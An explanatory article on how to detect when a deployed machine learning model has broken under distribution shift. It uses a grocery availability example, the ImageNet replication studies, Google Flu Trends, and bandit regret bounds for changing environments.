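# Detecting when a learned mapping has become invalid: verification, feedback and distribution shift

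## What a learned mapping is and how a change in the world breaks it

A learned mapping is a rule, fitted to past cases, that turns an input into a prediction or an action. Spam filters contain one, and so does the software that flags suspicious card payments. Somebody collects cases with answers already on record, a learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those answers, and the rule then goes to work on new cases. This only makes sense if the new cases come from much the same world as the old ones. The world changes, though, and a rule that was right at the start can turn wrong without anything inside it changing. It goes on giving the same answer to the same input, with the same confidence as before. (Overfitting is a different fault: an overfitted rule copies accidents of its training cases and was never right about new ones.)

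One example is a grocery delivery service whose customers order through an app and whose workers collect the orders from store shelves. The store reserves nothing in advance, so the service uses a model to predict whether each item is on the shelf, given the product, the store, the day of the week and the hour. The outcome, called a label in machine learning, is the true answer, which the service learns once the worker has looked. Instacart, the North American grocery company, runs a similar system. Its model estimates the probability that each item is in each store, and its shoppers supply the outcomes whenever they scan an item or mark it "not found". The model in our example is simpler and only answers yes or no. When the service approved the model, it was wrong about 5% of the ordered items.

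Then a supplier starts delivering pasta and tinned goods after lunch instead of overnight. Customers still order the same items at the same hours. At nine on a Tuesday morning, the model still predicts that the spaghetti is on the shelf, because it was there on nearly every Tuesday in the training data. The worker finds none. The model's predictions are now wrong for 15% of the ordered items.

### Risk and tolerance

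A loss is a number that scores one prediction against its outcome. The plainest version charges 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a mapping f at time t is its expected loss on cases that the environment produces at that time:

R_t(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P_t

Here X is the input, Y the outcome, and P_t the joint distribution, which gives how often the environment produces each combination of the two at time t. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues note in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012) that with the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer. In the example, the risk at the time of approval, R_0(f), is 0.05, and after the supplier's change R_t(f) is 0.15, although the function f is the same. Nobody observes either risk directly, so the service has to estimate both from cases with known outcomes.

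A service can give some mistakes more weight than others. Instacart describes a trade-off between a cautious setting, which hides items that the store has, and a generous one, which offers items that the shopper then fails to find. If a missing item has a weight of 5 and a hidden item a weight of 1, the risk can rise while the plain error rate hardly changes, because more of the mistakes are missing items.

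How much worse is too much worse? Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, leave that to the user, who fixes a tolerance ε in advance. A shift is harmful, and the mapping has broken, when

R_t(f) > R_0(f) + ε.

Suppose the grocery service sets ε at 5 percentage points. Its limit is then 10%, so the supplier's change breaks the model, but a rise to 7% would not have. The tolerance is a business decision. A service that can retrain easily has reason to choose a smaller one than a service that must call in an expert every time. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a relative limit, (1 + ε)R_0(f), or a fixed one, such as a minimum accuracy of 80%.

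When the environment may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this definition to the average risk since monitoring began rather than the current risk, as do Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. This average responds slowly to change. If the grocery model runs for 100 days at 5% and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 100 days to reach the 10% limit, while R_t(f) passes it on the first day after the jump. The two definitions agree on when a model became invalid if it was bad from its first day in use, but can differ by months if it went bad later.

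### What can change

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, meaning which items customers order, from which stores and at what hours. P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for a given input, such as the chance that a particular store has spaghetti on the shelf at nine on a Tuesday.

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but P(Y|X) does not. Suppose the grocery model errs on 2.5% of packaged goods, which make up 80% of ordered items, and on 15% of fresh food, which makes up the other 20%. Its risk is then 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%. If a promotion on tinned goods raises the packaged share, the risk falls. If customers shift heavily towards fresh food, the risk rises, even though each item is as likely to be on the shelf as before.

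A concept shift changes P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome for a given input. The supplier's new timetable causes one, and the model's error on packaged goods rises from 2.5% to 15%.

| Situation | Packaged share of orders | Error on packaged | Error on fresh | Risk | Above the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 80% | 2.5% | 15% | 5% | No |
| Promotion on tinned goods | 88% | 2.5% | 15% | 4% | No |
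| Swing to fresh food | 20% | 2.5% | 15% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Supplier's new timetable | 80% | 15% | 15% | 15% | Yes |

A concept shift often has a cause that the model's inputs leave out. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) gives the example of a system that predicts temperature from place and date alone and goes wrong as the climate changes. In the grocery case, the missing input is the delivery timetable. If the model had included it, the chance of finding spaghetti *given the timetable* might well have stayed the same, and the supplier's change would have counted as a covariate shift towards timetables that the model had rarely seen. The model could still have failed. The type of a shift therefore depends on which inputs the model was given as well as on what changed in the world.

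In label shift, the overall share of each outcome, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) consider medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms.

In a grocery version, the model's input is a photograph of an item's place on the shelf. Of every 100 items, 90 are present and 10 are missing. Half the photographs of missing items are unclear, because neighbouring packets slide into the gap, and so are one in ten photographs of present items. The model reads the clear photographs correctly and answers "on the shelf" to all the unclear ones. This is the best answer because only 5 of the 14 unclear photographs show a missing item, so the model makes 5 errors in 100. Then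 a shortage triples the number of missing items to 30. Photographs of present items and of missing items look just as they did before, but 15 of the 22 unclear ones now show a missing item. The model's answer to an unclear photograph is now usually wrong, and its risk has risen to 15%.

This example also shows that label shift overlaps with the other two types. Webb, Hyde and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) also changes, and in the photograph case both do. Moreno-Torres and colleagues try to separate the types by causation. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the input causes the outcome, and label shift (which they call prior probability shift) for problems where the outcome causes the input. Webb and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because in many real tasks some inputs cause the outcome, others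 are effects of it, and others only share a cause with it. They seem to be right about the grocery service, whose model could easily use both a timetable and a photograph as inputs.

### Changed data and broken mappings

A mapping f has broken when its risk, the expected value of a particular loss under P(X, Y), exceeds a limit that somebody chose. If f and the loss stay fixed, the risk can change only when P(X, Y) changes, so a mapping that used to work can break only if the data changed. But a change in the data doesn't always break the mapping. The promotion on tinned goods changed the data, and the model got better.

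Podkopaev and Ramdas conclude that whether to raise an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful or benign, and that knowing whether it is a covariate or label shift does not settle this. In one of their examples, two classes of points come from bell-shaped distributions centred four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. A mapping that draws its line halfway between the centres misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so its risk stays at about 2.3% despite the large label shift. A monitor that tested only whether the data had changed would raise a needless alarm.

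Concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), often lowers a mapping's accuracy, but it can also raise it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, write that such a change moves the boundary between the classes and lowers accuracy. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a factory makes two products in equal numbers, each defective 10% of the time, and then an improvement halves the defect rate of one of them. This is a pure concept shift, because P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. A mapping that always answers "no defect" was wrong on 10% of products before the improvement and is wrong on 7.5% after it. The example is consistent with Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), who in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* call the connection between a model's loss and a change in P(Y|X) "rather vague" and heavily dependent on the kind of model.

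Because risk is an average, it can hide a failure that affects only a small share of cases. Suppose fresh food shrinks to 5% of orders while the model's predictions for it become no better than a coin toss. The risk is then 0.95 × 2.5% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 4.9%. The mapping has not broken by the definition above, even though its predictions are useless to customers ordering fresh food. A service that cares about those customers has to set a separate risk limit for fresh food.

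### Pace, and a muddle over names

Shifts also differ in how they unfold. A sudden change replaces the old pattern all at once, as when the supplier switches every store to the new timetable on one Monday. In a gradual change, the old and new patterns coexist until the new one takes over, as when the stores switch one by one. A recurring change brings back an earlier pattern, as when the supplier uses the afternoon timetable every December. The boundaries between these types are a matter of convention. In the formal definitions of Webb and colleagues, the user chooses how short a change must be to count as abrupt.

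Authors disagree on what to call these changes. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, as does *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026). Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer "dataset shift" for the general case and keep "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X) alone. Hinder and colleagues report that some writers use "concept shift" for abrupt changes and "concept drift" only for slow ones. Even covariate shift, the best-studied type, is defined inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a published definition under which P(Y|X) *does* change. It is therefore safer to rely on the formula a paper gives than on the term it uses.

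Some of the disagreement is substantive, such as whether seasonal change counts as drift. Khan and Sadaoui list seasonal spending as a case of recurrent drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) says that hotter summers and cooler winters are "not drift, just part of the concept", because people expect them. Whichever label is right, a deployed model that learned from several full years, with the date among its inputs, may still work in December, while one that learned from a single summer may fail.

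### Noticing, diagnosing, revising

Once a mapping has broken, somebody has to notice that the risk has passed the limit, diagnose what changed, and revise the mapping. Lu and colleagues divide the field similarly into detection, understanding (when, how and where the change happened) and adaptation, but their detection step looks for any change in the distribution, whether or not it is harmful.

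*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), published in Fortune, describes how the company detected, diagnosed and partly repaired a break in its availability predictions in spring 2020. From mid-March, a metric used to evaluate those predictions fell from 93% to 61%, which alerted the engineers. They traced the fall to panic buying. Customers were stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitizer and eggs, which changed the orders and emptied the shelves, so both factors of the joint distribution changed together. The engineers then trained the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, refreshed its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned its settings. By June the metric had recovered only to about 85%.

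A service can revise a model without first detecting a change. Khan and Sadaoui describe "passive" methods, which assume the world is always changing and update the model on every new batch of data. These methods handle slow change well, but they are time-consuming, and those that learn from outcomes need a steady supply of them. A service that revises only when necessary must first detect a problem, but it doesn't need to know the cause. The grocery service needs to learn that its error rate is above 10%, and can look into the supplier's timetable later. Instacart noticed a 32-point fall in accuracy. The grocery model's accuracy falls by 10 points, from 95% to 85%, so the service must check more orders to distinguish the fall from bad luck, and the model's answers look the same as they did the week before.

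## How a broken mapping differs from an overfitted one

When the grocery service finds that its model is wrong for 15% of ordered items, the world may have changed since training, or the model may have been overfitted and never accurate in use. Either fault can produce good results on the training cases and the same number of mistakes in use. To tell them apart, the service has to know when the model's accuracy dropped.

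### Three parts of the risk

The training error is the average loss on the cases from which the mapping learned. The risk at time t is then

R_t(f) = training error + (R_0(f) − training error) + (R_t(f) − R_0(f))

This is true of any mapping, because the added terms cancel. The first bracket is the generalization gap, which is how much worse the mapping does on fresh cases from the same environment than on its training cases. Overfitting enlarges this gap. The second bracket is the effect of shift, which is negative if a change helps, as the promotion on tinned goods did.

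Suppose another model keeps every past order and predicts that each new order will have the same outcome as the most similar past one. It makes no mistakes on its training cases, because each order is most similar to itself. But some of those orders had unusual outcomes, for example because a lorry broke down, and the model repeats these in its predictions. It is wrong on 20% of held-out cases, which are past orders that the engineers excluded from training. A year later, the stores still work the same way, and the model is still wrong 20% of the time. By contrast, the service's own model has an error of 4% on its training cases, 5% on held-out cases and 15% after the supplier's change.

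| Model | Training error | Generalization gap | Effect of shift | Risk in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing model, a year later | 0% | 20 points | 0 points | 20% |
| Grocery model, after the new timetable | 4% | 1 point | 10 points | 15% |

A held-out test shows that the memorizing model has overfitted before any customer relies on it. The grocery model correctly passes the same test, because its risk at that time was 5%. A more careful test of the same kind would not have helped, since all the held-out orders date from before the supplier's change. Holding out the latest month instead of a random sample is a little better, because it can reveal a change that has already begun. But a test on June's orders cannot detect a new timetable in September.

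### Why the remedies differ

Overfitting happens when a rule is too flexible for the number of cases it was learned from. More cases of the same kind reduce it, because one broken lorry affects the rule less among a million orders than among a thousand. Regularization also reduces it by penalizing complicated rules during training, which discourages the algorithm from fitting patterns that only a few cases support.

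Neither remedy corrects for the supplier's change, after which the spaghetti is no longer on the shelf at nine o'clock. A million more orders from before the change would only make the model's estimate of the old timetable more precise. They could also slow later relearning, because a model that weighs all its records equally adapts more slowly the more old ones it has. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, warn that after a change in P(Y|X) the existing data may be of no use in the new environment. The team may then have to collect new outcomes, or add an input that restores a stable relation, such as the delivery timetable.

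Old data remain more useful after a covariate shift. If customers start ordering more fresh food, past orders for fresh food are still correct examples, and the service can retrain with more weight on them.

### Overfitting to the test itself

All this depends on an unbiased estimate of R_0. Suppose engineers test 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 held-out orders, and every version has a true risk of 6%. Chance typically moves each measured error by about 0.75 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the lowest measured error will be about 4%, and the engineers will choose the version that achieved it. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. The engineers will then expect 4%, see 6% in use, and may suspect that the world has changed when it hasn't.

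Two studies in 2019 tried to measure how often this happens. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, which researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, far more than chance could explain with test sets of that size.

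The drop in accuracy could have come from years of tuning against the old test sets or from some difference between the old and new images. A single model's results can't show which, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of it. But the better models, which were mostly later ones, tended to lose slightly less. On ImageNet, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while that of the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

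Recht and colleagues also found that accuracy depended heavily on which correctly labelled images went into the test. Workers had selected the images that showed a given object, and some images were selected by more workers than others. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set when the new set contained the most-selected images, but 12 points lower when it matched the original's selection rates. They concluded that a difference in distribution was the most likely cause of the drop, though they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

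Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's share of votes from a small number of workers, in many cases about ten. The pool of new images probably contained more doubtful ones than ImageNet did, so some doubtful images got a high share by chance and were treated as clear. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop came from harder images, so it was an effect of shift rather than overfitting. Recht and colleagues had introduced that shift by accident while trying hard to avoid it.

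*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) mostly avoids this problem by using data from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end. The split is normally random, so both parts come from the same environment, and a gap between the scores reflects adaptive overfitting or chance.

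Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points in either direction. Five had larger gaps, but one of these had a split that was not properly random and the other four had very small test sets. Even among the top tenth of submissions in the most popular competitions, the gap was only about 1 point. But a finer statistical test found more gaps than chance alone would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that enters AI agents in past Kaggle competitions, uses the private scores for that reason.

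Roelofs and colleagues suggest that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than the reuse of test sets. That reading seems fair but narrow. Both studies looked at people who already tested on held-out cases. A team that skips this step can still end up with a model that memorizes its training cases.

### Dividing up the effect of a shift

More recent work tries to split the last bracket, R_t − R_0, into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from this formula, here in the notation used above:

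R_t(f) − R_0(f) = (E_t[Z_0(X)] − E_0[Z_0(X)]) + E_t[Z_t(X) − Z_0(X)]

Z_0(x) and Z_t(x) are the mapping's average losses on input x before and after the change. E_0 and E_t are averages over the old and new mixes of inputs. The first part measures the effect of changing the mix while keeping the old losses, and the second measures the effect of then changing the losses under the new mix.

Suppose the supplier's new timetable arrives just as fresh food grows from 20% to 40% of orders. The error on packaged goods rises from 2.5% to 15%, the error on fresh food stays at 15%, and the risk rises from 5% to 15%. At the old error rates, the new mix would have had a risk of 0.6 × 2.5% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.5%, so the changed mix accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the increase and the timetable accounts for the other 7.5.

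But the answer depends on the order of the steps. If the timetable changes first, it adds 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 points, and the changed mix then adds nothing, because both kinds of food now have the same error. Cai and colleagues instead compare the old and new losses on a shared mix, which gives most weight to inputs common both before and after. If an input's share is p before and q after, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q). Here the shared mix is 72% packaged and 28% fresh, and the timetable accounts for 0.72 × 12.5 = 9 points.

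| Method | Due to the mix of orders | Due to the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Change the timetable first | 0 points | 10 points |
| Compare on a shared mix | 1 point | 9 points |

The service therefore shouldn't rely much on the exact figures, but the timetable is the main cause under all three methods. A shared mix also helps with items that never appeared before the change. These items have no old loss to compare with the new one, and the method of Cai and colleagues puts them in a separate term.

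Each part of the drop in accuracy also has its own remedy. In the main example, a model trained to predict employment from West Virginia census data is right 70% of the time there but only 61% of the time in Maryland. If Maryland just has more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict, the team can reweight the West Virginia data. If similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, the team needs new outcome data from Maryland or better inputs. If Maryland has kinds of people the model rarely saw, a survey of those groups may be enough.

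Singh and colleagues then test whether either part has done serious damage in a subgroup that the average hides. They look for the input variables responsible only after this test.

All these calculations need outcomes from after the change, and practitioners often use rougher methods instead. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a procedure for credit-risk models that first tests whether a different mix of borrowers explains the loss of performance, then tests for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining loss to the model itself, which is consistent with concept shift. Any mistake in the earlier steps therefore ends up in the remainder. The evidence in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) is even less direct. The paper infers a concept shift because adjusting the alarm threshold of a sensor-monitoring model did not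 restore its performance.

In the fraud data used in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the inputs shifted over time, but a classifier trained on the earliest period showed no significant loss of performance later. In medicine, changes in the inputs are harder to separate from changes in how they relate to the outcome. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) notes that a new coding standard can change both the recorded inputs and the definition of the outcome at the same time.

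### Shortcuts

Some faults fit neither description well. For example, the version of the grocery model that reads photographs of shelves might be trained only on photographs from stores where staff hang a yellow tag wherever a product has run out. The easiest rule to learn is that a yellow tag means "missing". This is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers for a reason that holds only where the training data came from. The held-out photographs show the same tags, so the model passes its test with an error of, say, 3%. Then the service expands to stores that don't use tags. If 10% of items are missing there, the model calls them all present, and its risk is at least 10%.

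Under the decomposition, the whole increase is an effect of shift, because R_0 was low for photographs from the tagged stores. But a gap on the shelf still means the same thing, and most engineers would say that the model had never learned the task. As with overfitting, the fault was there from the start, and testing a few photographs from another store could have revealed it. The model needs photographs from stores without tags, because the remedies for overfitting don't work here. More photographs from the same stores contain more yellow tags, and a penalty on complicated rules may favour the tag, which is simpler to recognize than a gap.

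Engstrom and colleagues make a similar distinction between models that overfit a test set and models that are sensitive to irrelevant details of how the dataset was made, such as who labelled it.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. In the United States, its estimates came about two weeks ahead of the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It failed badly in the winter of 2012–13. For the week starting 13 January 2013, it estimated 10.56%, while the CDC reported 4.52%.

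In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues attributed Google Flu Trends' errors to both overfitting and changes in the world. The developers had checked 50 million search terms to find those that best matched only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by chance. They had to remove searches about high school basketball, which has a similar season to flu. The original model missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern, and Google updated the model that year.

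Meanwhile, Google kept changing its search engine. It reported in 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional searches, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could produce more flu-related searches for the same amount of flu, which would be a concept shift caused by Google itself. From August 2011 to September 2013, Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. This looks more like a shift than overfitting, because there is no particular reason for overfitting to produce overestimates for two years.

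Google's own team had already given a different explanation. Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013) argued in *Google Disease Trends* that alarming news coverage had led people to search for flu. The system's filter for such spikes was built for bursts of a few days, but the coverage lasted all season. The team also reported that, for the worst week, the same model retrained on data from 2003 to 2012 would have estimated 8.21% and a regularized model 5.82%, compared with the CDC's 4.52%. The gap between the two models does not measure how much of the error was overfitting, because the regularized model also gave each search term its own weight, and they developed it after seeing the season go wrong.

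In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues called the evidence for the media explanation tenuous. The estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, well before the heavy coverage. Google's updated model was still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues' own explanation is also hard to test, because Google never published the search terms.

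Outcome data that Google could have used to correct the model were available throughout. Projecting forward from three-week-old CDC figures gave a more accurate estimate for the current week than Google's model did. According to Copeland and colleagues, the team evaluated the model after every flu season but did not update it each year because the 2009 version had performed well in the seasons that followed.

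## Why a learner that stops checking stays wrong and stays confident

Good results led Google's team to leave its flu model alone, and such results can also lead people to stop checking. Checking takes effort, and it seems less worthwhile after each success because the next prediction looks less likely to be wrong.

Suppose the grocery service couldn't see what its workers found on the shelves and had to pay 10 pence to check a prediction. A wrong prediction that nobody catches costs £5 in refunds and lost business, so a check is worth paying for when the chance of an error is above 2%. For spaghetti, the service starts with no idea of the error rate and checks every prediction. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for this situation, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next prediction is wrong after n right ones in a row. This is about 8% after 10 right predictions and just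 under 2% after 49, so the service then stops checking.

Then the supplier moves its deliveries to the afternoon. The spaghetti is missing every morning, but the estimate stays just under 2%, because only another check could change it. The service's decision to stop checking followed from the evidence and from the assumption that the error rate is fixed.

In his Astral Codex Ten essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", Scott Alexander describes a security guard who also stops checking. Whenever the guard hears a noise, he goes to see whether it is a robber, and it is always the wind. Eventually he ignores every noise. He is right 99.9% of the time, but he is useless because his employer needs him only to notice the rare robber.

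But the guard's case involves a rare event rather than a changed world. Robberies are as rare now as when he started, so his rule's error rate has stayed tiny. The rule is bad only because a missed robbery does so much harm. Under a loss that gave robberies their proper weight, its risk would have been too high from the beginning, whereas the grocery model was good until the timetable changed.

Alexander also gives a social reason why checking stops. In another of his stories, a volcano has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting each year, and a queen promotes the advisers who always tell her that it won't. The advisers who examine the lava sometimes raise false alarms, for which she punishes them. False alarms are much more common than eruptions, so for centuries the advisers who never look have the better record.

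### Three learners after a break

Suppose a rule has been right in 950 of 1,000 trials, and its true success rate then drops from 95% to 50%. How soon a learner's estimate catches up depends on whether the learner still sees outcomes and how much weight it gives to old ones.

A frozen learner receives no more outcomes, so its estimate stays at 95% permanently. A deployed model with fixed parameters is in this position until somebody retrains it.

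An averaging learner sees every outcome but assumes that the success rate is fixed, so it counts all trials equally. After n more trials, its expected estimate is

(950 + 0.5n) / (1,000 + n)

which reaches 75% at n = 800. The delay is proportional to the length of the record. With 9,500 successes in 10,000 trials, the learner would need 8,000 more.

A windowed learner averages only the last 50 trials. Each new trial replaces the oldest and lowers the expected estimate by 0.9 percentage points, so the estimate reaches 75% after about 23 trials.

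| Learner | Estimate 23 trials after the break | After 100 | After 800 | After 8,000 | Typical chance error before the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.7 points |
| Averaging | 94% | 91% | 75% | 55% | 0.7 points |
| Windowed (last 50) | 74% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.1 points |

As the last column shows, an estimate from 50 trials is more than four times as noisy as one from 1,000. This matters more when the drop is small. The grocery model's accuracy falls only from 95% to 85%, and a window of 50 orders shows 90% or less about one time in ten even when nothing has changed. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, describe the choice of window length as a tension between remembering and forgetting. Keeping more observations makes the estimate less noisy but risks biasing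 it.

The same choice appears in many learning algorithms as a step size, or learning rate. A running average follows the rule

new estimate = old estimate + s × (outcome − old estimate)

with s = 1/n at the nth trial. By the 1,001st trial, an outcome moves the estimate by only a thousandth of the difference. A learner that keeps s at 4% has about the same noise as the window of 50. Its estimate passes 75% after about 15 trials, but then approaches 50% more slowly than the windowed one.

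Engineers also often shrink a neural network's learning rate during training so that its parameters settle. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained one image classifier with a rate that fell in stages to 0.05% of its initial value. If the world changed and training continued at that final rate, the network would probably adapt very slowly.

Bayesian learners can have the same fault. Such a learner keeps a probability for every possible success rate and updates these probabilities after each outcome. If it assumes a single fixed rate, more data generally makes it more certain, even if that assumption is false. After the 800 trials in the example, it has recorded 1,350 successes in 1,800 trials. It therefore puts the rate at 75%, give or take about 1 point, although the true rate was 95% and then 50%.

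A Bayesian model can also allow for change. Suppose it assumes a 1-in-1,000 chance, before each trial, that the success rate drops from 95% to 50%. A failure is ten times as likely after the drop as before it, so three failures in a row raise the odds of a drop from about 1 to 1,000 to about even. A learner that didn't know the new rate in advance would need more evidence. If outcomes stop arriving, the probability that the drop has happened still rises, reaching about 50% after 700 unseen trials. Unlike the frozen learner, this one becomes less certain when it stops checking, which gives it a reason to resume. Its weakness is that it has to assume a chance of change, and a record from before the first break contains little evidence about what that chance is.

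### When only the chosen option shows its reward

Unlike in these examples, the learner's decisions in a bandit problem affect which outcomes it sees. In each round, it chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Suppose that when spaghetti is missing, the grocery service offers the customer either linguine or penne instead. It learns whether the customer accepts the one it offered, but not whether they would have accepted the other.

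The usual measure of a policy (a rule for choosing) is its regret, the expected difference in total reward between always choosing the option that is best at the time and following the policy. In a fixed world, the regret of a good policy grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. One such policy, UCB-1, adds to each option's average reward a bonus proportional to √(log t / N), where t is the current round and N is the number of times it has tried the option, and chooses the option with the highest sum. The bonus makes the policy retry an option that looks bad, but less and less often.

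Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that this thrift is dangerous when rewards can change. If a policy's expected regret over T rounds of a fixed world is R, then there is a world with just two changes in which its expected regret is at least

C × T / R, with C = 32δΔ / (27α).

Here Δ is the amount by which the worse option trails the best one at first, and δ is the amount by which it leads after improving. The constant α measures how much information a single reward gives about the improvement. None of the three depends on T. If a policy's regret R in a fixed world is of order log T, the bound is of order T/log T, so the policy cannot guarantee regret of any lower order once rewards may change.

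The proof uses a change that the policy is likely to miss. Suppose customers accept linguine more often than penne, and the policy offers penne N times, on average, in T rounds, where the theorem requires N to lie between 64/(9α) and T/(4α). The proof divides the T rounds into equal blocks and considers worlds in which penne becomes the better option during one block and then goes back to normal. The policy can distinguish such a world from one where nothing changes only by offering penne during that block. If each block is about T/N rounds long, ignoring constants, the policy offers penne about once per block, and one customer's answer is too little evidence to reliably show a change. So there must be a block in which the policy mostly keeps offering linguine and loses δ per round, for a total loss of order T/N. Since N equals R/Δ when there are two options, this loss is of order T/R.

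With T = 1,000,000, the natural logarithm of T is about 14. Ignoring constants, the policy offers penne about 14 times, which leaves gaps of about 72,000 rounds on average. If penne took a lead of 10 percentage points at the start of such a gap, the service would lose about 7,200 acceptances before it next offered penne. Later gaps are longer than this average, because most trials come early when their number grows as log t. The policy makes fewer than one trial in the second half of the million rounds.

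A policy can improve its regret guarantee for changing worlds by trying penne more often, but this increases its regret in a fixed world. The product of the two regrets is at least C × T, so at least one of them must be of order √T or larger.

A learner that stops checking can stay wrong even when rewards aren't noisy. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) gives a short proof using two options with fixed losses. The first always has a loss of 1/2. The second starts with a loss of 1 and may later switch to 0. If no switch occurs in a million rounds, a player who tries the second option at least 500 times on average has an expected extra loss of at least 250. If the player tries it fewer than 500 times on average, divide the rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In at least one block, the player has a better-than-even chance of never trying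 the second option. If the switch comes at the start of that block, the expected extra loss is again at least 250. A player who saw the losses of both options would notice the switch after one round, so the extra loss would not grow with the number of rounds.

### Policies that forget

Garivier and Moulines analysed two ways to adapt UCB-1 to a changing world. The discounted policy weights a reward from k rounds ago by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. The sliding-window policy uses only the last τ rounds. Each policy counts trials the same way when computing N, the number of trials used in the bonus. If the policy hasn't tried penne for a while, its old trials of penne lose weight or drop out of the window, so N shrinks and the bonus grows until the policy offers penne again. Discounting only the average reward would not achieve this, because an option's average does not rise just from going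 untried.

Both policies come within a logarithmic factor of the √T bound when the number of changes is fixed and known. For a million rounds with two changes and rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines's formula gives a window of about 5,300 rounds. But if the reward distributions never change, a policy with this window may try the worse option about 1,600 times, ignoring constants, where UCB-1 would try it about 14 times. The formula also requires the number of changes in advance, which operators of real services rarely know. And if changes occur at a steady rate, the upper bound on regret grows in proportion to T.

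In another simulation by Garivier and Moulines, option 1 paid out half the time over 10,000 rounds. Option 3 paid out 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid out 90% of the time. UCB-1 reacted quickly to the improvement because it had tried option 3 so rarely that its estimate was still uncertain. After round 5,000 it took a very long time to return to option 1. Its average for option 3 now included a long run of good rewards, so it had the averaging learner's problem even though it was still choosing option 3 and receiving the lower rewards. The discounted and sliding-window policies returned much sooner.

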